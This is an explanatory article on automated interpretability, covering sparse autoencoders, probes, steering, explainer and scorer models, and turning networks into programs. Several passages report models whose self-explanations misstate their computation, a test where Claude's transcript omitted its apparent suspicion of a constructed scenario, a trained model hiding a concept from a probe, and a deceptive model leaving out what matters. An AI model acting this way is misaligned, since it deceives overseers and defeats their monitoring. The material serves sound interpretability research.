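# Automated interpretability: using models to explain other models, and choosing the form of the explanation

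## What automated interpretability is and the terms it uses

Automated interpretability means using one AI model to explain what happens inside another. It is a branch of interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. People design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on, and it leaves no explanation of what they do. Early researchers mostly inspected a network's components by eye, one at a time. Language models now do much of this work. They write descriptions of components, test them against the network and, in some systems, run the experiments as well.

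### From text to activations

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the list at "bank" can take up something from "river" a word earlier. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list and leave the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work, apart from a normalisation step, as

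h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer and one token position. A 1,000-token text run through a 50-layer model therefore yields 50,000 activations from the residual stream alone, and each may contain thousands of numbers.

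A neuron is one entry of such a list, as the network itself computes it. The word suits lists inside the MLP better than those in the residual stream. Inside the MLP, the network multiplies the incoming activation by a matrix of weights to get a much longer list, applies a simple function to each entry separately, and multiplies again to return to the original length. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The individual entries matter there because the function acts on them one at a time. Nothing singles them out in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a model with the same behaviour and completely different entries. For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually keeps the word "neuron" for lists like those inside the MLP.

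### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Some neurons represent only one thing, but most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they represent more than one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a pattern in activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. In most work the pattern is a direction, meaning a fixed ratio among the activation values. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors demonstrated superposition in a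 small network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, meaning usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times out of five, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

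The pentagon arrangement is worthwhile only if non-neighbouring features are seldom active together. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the small positive ones are a tolerable error. But if two non-neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, their sum points along the direction of the feature between them. That feature then reads 0.62 although it is absent, while the two active features read only 0.19 each.

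Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what generalises from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Polysemantic neurons still clearly pose a practical problem, because a short description of a neuron may have no single thing to describe.

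### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z, often four to eight times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each entry of z, and these directions make up the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the activation, as ĥ, by adding up the few active directions, each multiplied by its strength in z. The standard training loss is

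‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths, so that training favours using few of them. λ sets the weight of the second term, and a higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers also hold each dictionary direction at length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long, with no gain in sparsity. A later variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

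Training an SAE produces a set of numbered directions without names. A person or a model has to read the texts that activate each feature and work out what they have in common. The dictionary is also not unique, since training with a different random seed produces a different one. Barez and colleagues list this problem along with features that never activate, duplicate features, and general features that are absorbed into more specific ones. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, opinion of SAEs worsened in 2024 and 2025, as closer inspection showed that a feature labeled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. It is safest to treat SAE features as one workable way of dividing up an activation.

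### Probes and steering

A researcher who already knows what to look for can use a simpler tool, such as a probe, which is a small classifier that reads one fact from activations. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with a network of three neurons. Averaging the activations from many texts about cats gives something like [0.8, 0, 0.35], which serves as the cat direction. To score a new activation, the researcher multiplies it by the cat direction entry by entry and adds the products. The score is about 0.67 for [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] and about 0.04 for [0, 0.9, 0.1], so a cut-off between the two gives a crude cat detector. Real probes work in thousands of dimensions and usually learn their weights from labelled examples, with and without cats.

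A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. An elaborate probe may also succeed by fitting noise. One remedy is to also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and count only the difference in accuracy as evidence that the activation contains the information.

Steering tests whether a model uses the information it represents, by adding a vector to the model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a refusal direction v by subtracting the average activation on prompts that a model answers from the average on prompts that it refuses. Replacing an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, pushes the model towards refusing, and a negative α pushes it away. This gives causal evidence that a probe alone cannot. It does not fully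 explain how refusal works, because one vector may disturb several features at once and other directions may carry the same information.

### Subject model, explainer and scorer

The subject model is the network being explained. The explainer is the model that writes the explanation, which for a neuron or feature is often a few words long. The scorer is the model or procedure that tests the explanation against the subject model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) combined these roles in a procedure that others have since copied. The explainer describes a neuron, the scorer predicts the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, that the explainer, GPT-4,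 was far larger than the subject, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

The scorer is needed because an explanation can be convincing but wrong. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it believable, and faithful if it is true of what the subject model represents or computes. For example, if the explainer sees only passages about Lagos, Lima and Paris for the neuron that fires for cities, dates, code and names, it might write "city names". A reader who checks those passages would agree, even though the description is wrong about most of what the neuron does.

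A correct description of when a neuron activates may not explain what effect its activation has. OpenAI's summary of the 2023 work gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Activates on full stops" fits both possibilities, so researchers have to change the activation and observe what follows to tell them apart.

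### Why people automate

The first reason is that models have too many neurons for people to examine by hand. The GPT-2 model in that work has 307,200. At five minutes each, a person would need 25,600 hours to look at them all, or nearly thirteen years of full-time work, and GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. SAEs add to the work because they extract millions of features from a large model.

The other reason is that asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute. A language model will do so, but its training rewards text that resembles human explanations, whether or not the text matches the computation. Barez and colleagues describe models that contradict themselves when a question is reworded, and models that give a memorised answer and then justify it with a derivation they never carried out. A model's explanation may also leave things out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*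 (2026) describes a simulated blackmail test in which Claude wrote nothing about suspecting a test, while a tool that turns activations into text produced "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic warns that the tool can also be wrong, so the example is only suggestive. But if the tool's output was accurate, anyone relying on the transcript would have drawn the wrong conclusion from Claude's good behaviour.

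Some researchers hope to make self-explanation trustworthy. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) proposes the privileged access hypothesis, which says that a model trained to describe its own internals will do so more accurately than a different model given the same training. Some evidence supports this, since explainers that start as copies of the subject model usually outperform those that start from a different model. However, Song and colleagues (2026) found that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predict that of other models. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but unreliable in general, which seems about right.

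One drawback of automation is that an explainer with a systematic fault repeats it in every description it writes, whereas a group of people would make somewhat different mistakes. The survey's proposed safeguards include having experts check a random sample of the descriptions, say 5%, without knowing which ones have already passed other tests.

### A short history

Automatic labelling of units began with image networks. *Network Dissection* (2017) matched individual units to labelled visual concepts, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) used the method to compare networks with different architectures and training tasks. In 2022, MILAN produced natural-language descriptions of units in image networks. In May 2023, Bills and colleagues extended the idea to language models, using GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2, though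 most of the descriptions scored poorly. Researchers then moved from neurons to features, and by mid-2024 they were running SAEs on models with billions of parameters and using language models to label the results. Other work replaced lists of example texts with trained activation readers, language models that take an activation as input and produce text about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other turns the text back into the activation.

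### Explaining a network and training one to be explainable

The methods in that history all explain the subject model as training left it, and anyone with access to its activations can try them. A developer who controls the training can also change the network so that explanations of a chosen kind fit it better. OpenAI reported an early hint of this in 2023, when models trained with different activation functions got higher explanation scores.

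There are several ways to make a network easier to explain. One is to route its computation through a set of concepts that people have named in advance. This makes the result easy to read but reduces accuracy wherever the set leaves out something the task needs. Another is to restrict the network's structure, for instance by allowing few non-zero weights, and let it learn its own features. A third is to add an interpretability penalty, a term in the training loss that is lower when the network is easier to explain in the chosen way. How much of this is necessary depends partly on how readable ordinary networks already are, and some recent work finds that the wide inner layer of the MLP is more readable than commonly thought.

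Retraining a network also carries a risk that explaining a finished one does not. Astral Codex Ten describes how a model that is penalised during training for activations along the cat direction, but still rewarded for predicting text about cats, can come to represent cats along a different direction. The probe then stops detecting the information, although the model still contains it.

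## Choosing the form of explanation to ask for

Before running any method, a user has to decide what to explain, what form the explanation should take, who will read it, and how to tell whether it worked. These choices depend on one another. Even an accurate three-word label does little to help someone predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and someone sorting through a million features can't read a page about each.

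### What to explain, and for whom

The smallest thing to explain is a unit, such as a neuron or an SAE feature. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) also covers attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention layer, and circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. A user may instead want to explain one activation (what the model represents at one point in one text) or a whole behaviour, such as refusing a request.

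Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, distinguish global explanations, which cover a model's general patterns, from local ones, which give the reasons for one decision. Someone checking a lending model for bias needs a global explanation, while a rejected applicant needs a local one. The choice also depends on the reader's time and expertise. A doctor at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist may have hours. Experts may prefer a longer explanation that confirms what they know over a shorter, more opaque one. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these points as hypotheses to test.

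### The available forms

The most common form of explanation is a short label, such as "city names". Free prose can include conditions and exceptions. An explanation can also be an answer to a question, which covers only what the user asked, or a program, which a computer can run. Another form is a set of weights on named concepts, which show how strongly each concept counts towards the output.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which can be useful without showing how the model works. Labels, prose and answers are usually post-hoc. The strictest kind of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton estimates that most people could do this for a linear model with 20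 parameters, but few could keep a thousand in mind. By this standard, a very long list of rules is no more interpretable than a neural network.

A weaker kind of transparency, decomposability, requires only that each input, parameter and calculation make sense on its own. Weights on named concepts are meant to provide this, but they are easy to misread. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who saw a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu, when the more likely reason is that vulnerable people get vaccinated more often.

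### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the tests of an explanation into three levels:

- **Application-grounded** tests use real people and real tasks. If the explanation is for doctors, the test is whether they diagnose patients better with it. A good baseline is how much an explanation written by a person would have helped.
- **Human-grounded** tests use real people and simplified tasks, which often makes it possible to recruit people without special training. A participant might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output on a new input, or work out which change to the input would change the output.
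- **Functionally grounded** tests use no people. They measure a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few non-zero weights a model has, and they need separate evidence that the stand-in matters to people.

The explanation scores that Bills and colleagues introduced are functionally grounded, because a model predicts the activations from the description. A high score does not establish that a person could do the same. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the claim should match the test, so a claim that descriptions help auditors find faults needs to be tested with auditors.

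The form of an explanation limits which of these tests a user can run. A label for a neuron supports predictions about when the neuron activates, so a scorer can grade thousands of labels with little compute, but a label usually supports no prediction about the model's output. A program yields an output for any valid input, and a computer can compare that output with the network's. Prose often mixes several claims, some too vague to test, so someone has to separate them before scoring. An explanation given as a conversation can be tested only with a listener.

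In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how much the form of an explanation matters to readers. They asked an explainer to describe features either in ordinary prose or in a small pattern language. In this language, a "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any grammatical variant of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category. A feature that activates on times followed by "p.m." is described as a field for times followed by the symbol "p.m.".

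The patterns were about as accurate as the prose on automatic measures. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard prose methods. When the explainer described the same feature from different samples of text, it produced the identical pattern 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the prose methods. This consistency helps researchers find duplicate features, because two features that do the same thing are more likely to get the same description.

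Boggust and colleagues then gave descriptions to 24 AI experts and asked them to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that would not. The experts did as well or better with patterns than with prose on 9 of the 12 features. Extra detail in the prose sometimes misled them. One feature activated on variants of "expected to", and its prose description added that the phrase indicates anticipation. One participant therefore wrote a near miss that merely mentioned the phrase, but it activated the feature strongly. Some patterns were too short. One feature activated on days of the week within full sentences, but its pattern specified only days of the week, so many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

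The study was small, and all the participants came from the researchers' own institution. The researchers also chose features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study tested how well people use accurate descriptions, which an explainer will not always supply.

### One behaviour in four forms

A network that plays the video game Breakout is a good example because people can explain it in several forms and check each one. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that play a simplified version on a 10 × 10 grid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote one of these networks by choosing all 20,486 weights itself instead of training the network. About 96% of the weights are zero, which makes the network far easier to explain than most.

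The label "plays Breakout" is correct, and a user can check it by letting the network play, but it fits bad players equally well. This network averages about 503 points, while networks that three other models wrote for the same game scored 336, 14 and 1. A user also can't tell from the label that a network Astra wrote for the standard game scores almost nothing when the board is upside down.

One form of explanation is an **answer to a question**, such as whether the network aims at particular bricks. It does not, because its choice of move doesn't depend on the bricks. The user can test this by adding and removing bricks and checking whether the move changes. The answer is precise, but a user who asks only about bricks won't learn how the network follows the ball.

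**Prose.** Two units track the ball's direction. Four others work out where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls, and the second layer steers the paddle there. Prose is the most useful form for understanding the strategy, and it suggests experiments, such as switching off a direction unit and checking whether the paddle goes to the wrong place. However, it does not specify a move for every board, so two readers could predict different moves from it.

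An explanation can take the form of a program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each working separately, to translate the network into Python. The models could analyse the weights but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. If either had chosen a different move, the comparison would have shown on which board.

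Even if a program's outputs match the network's perfectly, the network may arrive at its moves in a different way, since different procedures can give identical results. In this case, the two models' accounts also agreed with each other and with the design Astra described when it wrote the network, which is further evidence that the accounts are correct. A program also does not distinguish good moves from mistakes, and the programs the models extracted from the weaker networks reproduced those networks' flaws exactly.

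Trained networks are harder. Goworek and colleagues trained networks to play three games they had invented. From the weights, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what. It often named a familiar game even when the mechanics did not fit. The success with Breakout is therefore weak evidence that a model could write a correct program for an ordinary trained network.

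### Turning trained networks into programs

Researchers had already extracted programs from small trained networks without using a language model. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a procedure that turns a recurrent neural network into Python. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries information forward in an activation called the hidden state.

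MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly, then rewrites its weights in a simpler, equivalent form. It collects the network's hidden states from many inputs. On many simple tasks these fall into tight clusters, and MIPS assigns each cluster a set of integers or bits. It can then describe the network as a table that gives the next state and output for each combination of state and input. Finally, MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table.

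For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which stand for the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers and b is the carry, the extracted program computes

output = b XOR c XOR d, and new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

The XOR of three bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so this is ordinary column addition in base two. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. They could not have done this with a label or a prose explanation. But the proof covers only the program, and the network could still make mistakes on untested inputs.

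A correct program can still be unreadable. One version of MIPS's program for adding the last five numbers starts with variables set to 198 and 483 and updates another by the formula b − c − d − e + x + 480. It gives the right answers, but few readers could tell why. When MIPS simplifies the weights first, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. The difference is what Lipton calls simulatability, since a person can follow the second program in their head.

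MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, with three attempts at each task to write a program from example inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, which Michaud and colleagues took as evidence that the approaches complement each other. The comparison does not show how current language models would perform. Michaud and colleagues had also dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so all 32 successes came from networks that already worked. MIPS failed when the hidden states were too noisy to form a clean grid, or when the network stored information as continuous quantities, as it did when finding the most frequent number in a list.

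*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, a successor that handles continuous quantities by changing the architecture. Each module appends its output to the residual stream as a separate number instead of adding it to the total, which reduces the overlap between features. An attention head can only copy a number from one position, and each small MLP typically receives two numbers. The choices of what each head copies and which numbers each MLP receives begin as blends of many options, and training gradually narrows each choice to one option.

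After training, a procedure tests whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. It then finds a formula for each MLP and joins the pieces into a program. Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to MIPS on the discrete tasks both methods attempted, and they also extract programs for tasks with continuous intermediate values. They found that changing the architecture's constraints produces different but equivalent programs, so the extracted program partly reflects the designer's choices. The method requires training a network in this architecture from the start, so it can't be used on an existing language model.

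### Explanation as a conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes explanations that adapt to the reader, unlike a label or a program, which is the same for everyone. In agentic interpretability, a language model helps a person understand it through a multi-turn conversation. The model takes the initiative and keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing.

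Kim and colleagues mainly argue that good explanation resembles good teaching. A model that knows nothing about its listener has to guess what they need or explain everything at length. They are especially interested in knowledge that models have and people lack. Earlier researchers had taught chess grandmasters new concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. A model that could converse with a player might identify that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and set puzzles just beyond what the player can manage alone. Kim and colleagues want people to start while most models are still cooperative and people can still understand most of what the models know. The paper does not test these proposals in an experiment.

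Kim and colleagues admit that the approach would be hard to evaluate. They call the human "entangled" in the method because the person's replies help determine the explanation. Two people who start with the same question may have completely different conversations, so results are hard to reproduce and controlled comparisons are hard to run. The researchers suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development but still consider tests with people essential. One test is whether the person can predict the model's behaviour on new cases, such as which requests it will refuse. If the person wanted to improve the model, another test is whether it improved, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might have improved it just as much.

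An explanation fitted to the listener may also persuade without informing. Lipton warned that people who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy an audience may produce misleading but plausible ones. He compared this to admissions decisions that officials attribute to "leadership" when the real cause is racial or gender discrimination. Conversation makes the problem worse because the explainer can learn which account convinces the listener and repeat it. If success is measured by how satisfied the listener feels, an explanation that flatters the listener can score as well as one that teaches.

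Predictions on new cases are a better measure, because a listener who has gained only confidence will predict the model's behaviour no better than before. A careful study would record predictions and confidence before and after the conversation, and include a group that reads a fixed explanation.

Even this would not be enough if the model were deceptive, since it could explain its ordinary behaviour accurately and leave out the behaviour that matters. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may miss such behaviour and recommend methods that inspect a model's internals for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest questioning a model while altering its activations, then checking whether its answers contradict the effects of the changes. That seems worth trying, but an honest model might also give wrong answers, because models often do not know why they behave as they do.

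### What users have tested so far

*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant that lets people study a language model without writing code. The user uploads a model and asks a question, and the assistant chooses an interpretability tool, runs it and explains the result. In one example, the user asks how the model attends across tokens for the word "she". The assistant makes up a sentence about a woman named Maria going to the library and displays the attention pattern. In another, the user asks about gender bias, and the assistant runs a set of test prompts and reports scores.

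KnowThyself is more limited than what Kim and colleagues have in mind. A separate language model writes the explanations, and Prasai and colleagues do not describe it tracking what the user understands. They also report no user study. The assistant may well be easier to use than the underlying tools, but the two examples do not show that users form correct beliefs. A user could easily mistake the pattern in one invented sentence for the model's general treatment of "she".

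Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, shows why ease of use is not enough when choosing a form of explanation. Besides faithfulness and plausibility, Sun considers utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal. The thesis compares highlighted words, prose explanations and step-by-step reasoning. In one fact-checking example, the words highlighted as important are "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Individual highlights cannot show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence, but this connection can be stated directly in prose. Sun also includes a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdicts. This is the right kind of test for utility, though fact-checkers judging a verdict have different needs from researchers describing a feature.

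### What sets the form

Anyone who can run an explainer can change its prompt or the question, and anyone who trains one can also choose its training examples. Only someone who can train the subject model can change that model's loss or architecture.

| Lever | How it sets the form | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Instructions and sample answers set the format and length. | Boggust and colleagues got patterns instead of prose. | A new format does not guarantee a more accurate explanation. |
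| The question | It restricts the explanation to one aspect of the model. | A user asks whether a Breakout network aims at bricks. | The answer omits whatever the user did not think to ask. |
| The explainer's training examples | The explainer learns to write in the style of its examples. | Training on short labels encourages short labels. | The explainer can copy the style and still get the content wrong. |
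| The subject model's loss | An added term favours networks that suit the chosen form. | Michaud and colleagues found that a small penalty on the weights sometimes made hidden states easier to convert into integers. | It requires training the subject model and may reduce its accuracy. |
| The subject model's architecture | It restricts the computations that the network can learn. | Zhang and colleagues limited each module to simple operations; a concept bottleneck makes the network work through named concepts. | It usually means training a new network, which may perform worse if the task does not fit the restrictions. |

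## Writing descriptions of neurons and features from examples

Most published descriptions of neurons and SAE features come from one basic procedure. Researchers run a large body of text through the subject model, find the passages where a unit is active, and ask an explainer what those passages have in common. An invented SAE feature will show how this works and where it can go wrong. On a string of six tokens, its activations are:

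| The | muddy | bank | and | shore | loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

### From passages to a description

The text has to be varied, because the explainer can't describe a feature that never activates. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens through the model Gemma 2 9B in pieces of 256 tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never activated. That share fell to 5% with pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, and to 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data, even in short pieces.

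Next, the researcher picks a few passages for the explainer, often those with the highest activations. For the invented feature, these might all contain "bank", since "shore" activates it less strongly.

The explainer also has to know which tokens activated the unit. Bills and colleagues listed every token beside its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Many later researchers leave the text whole and put brackets around the active tokens. Choi, Huang and colleagues compared the two formats in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) and got better descriptions with brackets, probably because the numbers break up the text. In an example from the research group EleutherAI, the brackets surround "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in three unrelated sentences, so it is easy to guess that the feature responds to idioms.

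An explainer that sees only passages containing "bank" might describe the invented feature as "the word bank and money". The part about money is a guess from the word's usual meaning, and the activations don't support it. A revision step can catch this kind of mistake. The researcher asks the explainer for texts that could prove the description wrong and runs them through the subject model. If the description were right, "loan" would activate the feature and "shore" would not, but the activation is 0 on "loan" and 6 on "shore". After seeing these results, the explainer can write "land at the edge of water", which fits all six tokens.

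The prompt and the choice of explainer also affect the description. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, lists two for the same feature of Llama 3.1 8B. One explainer wrote only "weather", while another, with a different prompt, wrote a sentence that lists "forecast", "meteorologist" and "predict" among the words that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues found no significant gain from asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering. Choi and colleagues got lower scores when they tried this, which they attributed to less variety among the descriptions. Both groups used models from 2024, so these results may not hold for current ones.

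### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

Bills and colleagues used a correlation as their score, so 1 is perfect and a score near 0 means the description was useless for predicting activations. They found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which is about one in 300. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, with scores above 0.7. The average score was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues. Most of the neurons that GPT-4 explained well were not very interesting, and it could not explain many of the interesting ones well.

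Revision against counterexamples raised the scores, and so did using a more capable explainer. GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did.

A low score is hard to interpret, because the explainer may have missed a simple pattern or there may have been none to find. Bills and colleagues asked for short descriptions, but acknowledged that some neurons may be too complicated to describe briefly, or may represent a concept that people have no word for. They also warned that a high-scoring description describes only a correlation, so it could fail badly on text unlike the text they used. The method took a lot of compute and worked less well on larger subject models.

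Later results suggest that both the neurons and the method contributed to the mostly near-zero scores that Bills and colleagues got. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features score much higher than neurons with the same kind of pipeline. Choi and colleagues also explained neurons, but got typical scores of around 0.5 or more in each layer. Their scores are not strictly comparable with those of Bills and colleagues, because the subject models, texts and scorers all differed.

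### Describing SAE features by the million

Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline for SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer and showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each passage. With passages of that length, the descriptions cost about $200 per million features. One feature activated on phrases such as "return", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". This is accurate but broad, and a person might have written "going back" instead.

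Short passages take less compute to process, but they hide any pattern that depends on more than 32 tokens of context. Paulo and colleagues accepted this loss, reasoning that users could score descriptions with little compute and discard the bad ones. Showing the explainer more passages improved the descriptions slightly. Using a larger explainer also helped up to a point, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do much better than Llama 70B. Both wrote descriptions about as good as a person's. The researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's results.

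### Writing many descriptions and keeping the best

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, devoted far more resources to each unit. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neurons in this model can take large negative or large positive values, so they gave each neuron two descriptions. One neuron, for instance, is strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast".

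The main improvement was to have the explainer write many candidate explanations and use a scorer to choose among them. For one neuron, the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. Someone who read only the first explanation might have concluded that the neuron was uninterpretable.

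They then had GPT-4o mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring candidate directly. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts to match the best of 50 from the fine-tuned model. For the final database, the fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates for each direction of each neuron. The whole run cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. That is 230 times what Paulo and colleagues paid per feature, but it covers writing and scoring 50 candidates.

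Choi and colleagues compared the model's descriptions with those a human expert, one of the researchers, wrote for 100 neurons. The expert saw the same kind of passages and could revise each description after seeing its score. The model's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The scorer was trained on descriptions similar to the model's, which could have biased it, but a different scorer without this training also rated the model's descriptions higher, at 0.38 to 0.34. The expert wrote roughly three descriptions per neuron, while the model wrote 25. The comparison is good evidence that many attempts followed by a selection step can replace an expert, at least on this measure. It provides little evidence about whether the model writes a better description than a person on the first try.

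However, a trained scorer can learn links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a human reader, and selection will then favour descriptions that rely on them. Choi and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

### Strong and weak activations

The Transluce descriptions are based on the passages where each neuron is most active. These passages often show a clear pattern, but the pattern may not hold when the neuron is less active. While using their database, the Transluce researchers found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

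Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing passages on more than 500 features. Given only the passages with the strongest activations, the explainer wrote concise, specific descriptions that were good at ruling out text where the feature was inactive but missed many of its weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths gave better coverage, though some descriptions were too broad to be informative. For the invented feature, using only the strongest activations might produce "the word bank", while sampling the whole range might produce something like "outdoor places".

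Descriptions written from the wider range of activations scored better on average. The test favoured them because it drew a tenth of its activating passages from each tenth of the range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. But the usual practice is biased towards strong activations. A researcher who writes descriptions from the strongest activations and tests them mostly on strong ones will not discover what the descriptions miss.

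*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the passages with the strongest activations with five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. It takes the passages for writing and testing descriptions from separate sets of articles, so a description can't score well just by fitting the examples it was written from.

Mixing examples of different activation strengths assumes that weak and strong activations mean the same thing, which may be false. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) ties different concepts to different ranges of a unit's activation. A single description of such a unit would be wrong for part of its range. In one experiment on SAE features, suppressing a feature only when its activation fell in the range for a target concept removed the concept about as well as suppressing the feature entirely, and did less damage to related concepts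 and to the model's fluency.

### Units with several meanings

Most methods produce one description per unit, even when the unit is polysemantic. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced a method that produces five. PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activations. A separate model represents each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the passages into five groups. The explainer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, describes each group from its 20 highest-activating passages.

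Writing several descriptions of a neuron can help show whether it has more than one meaning. Earlier work had marked one neuron in the 47th layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. If a unit has one meaning, its five descriptions should be nearly the same, so PRISM measures their similarity to estimate how mixed the unit's meanings are.

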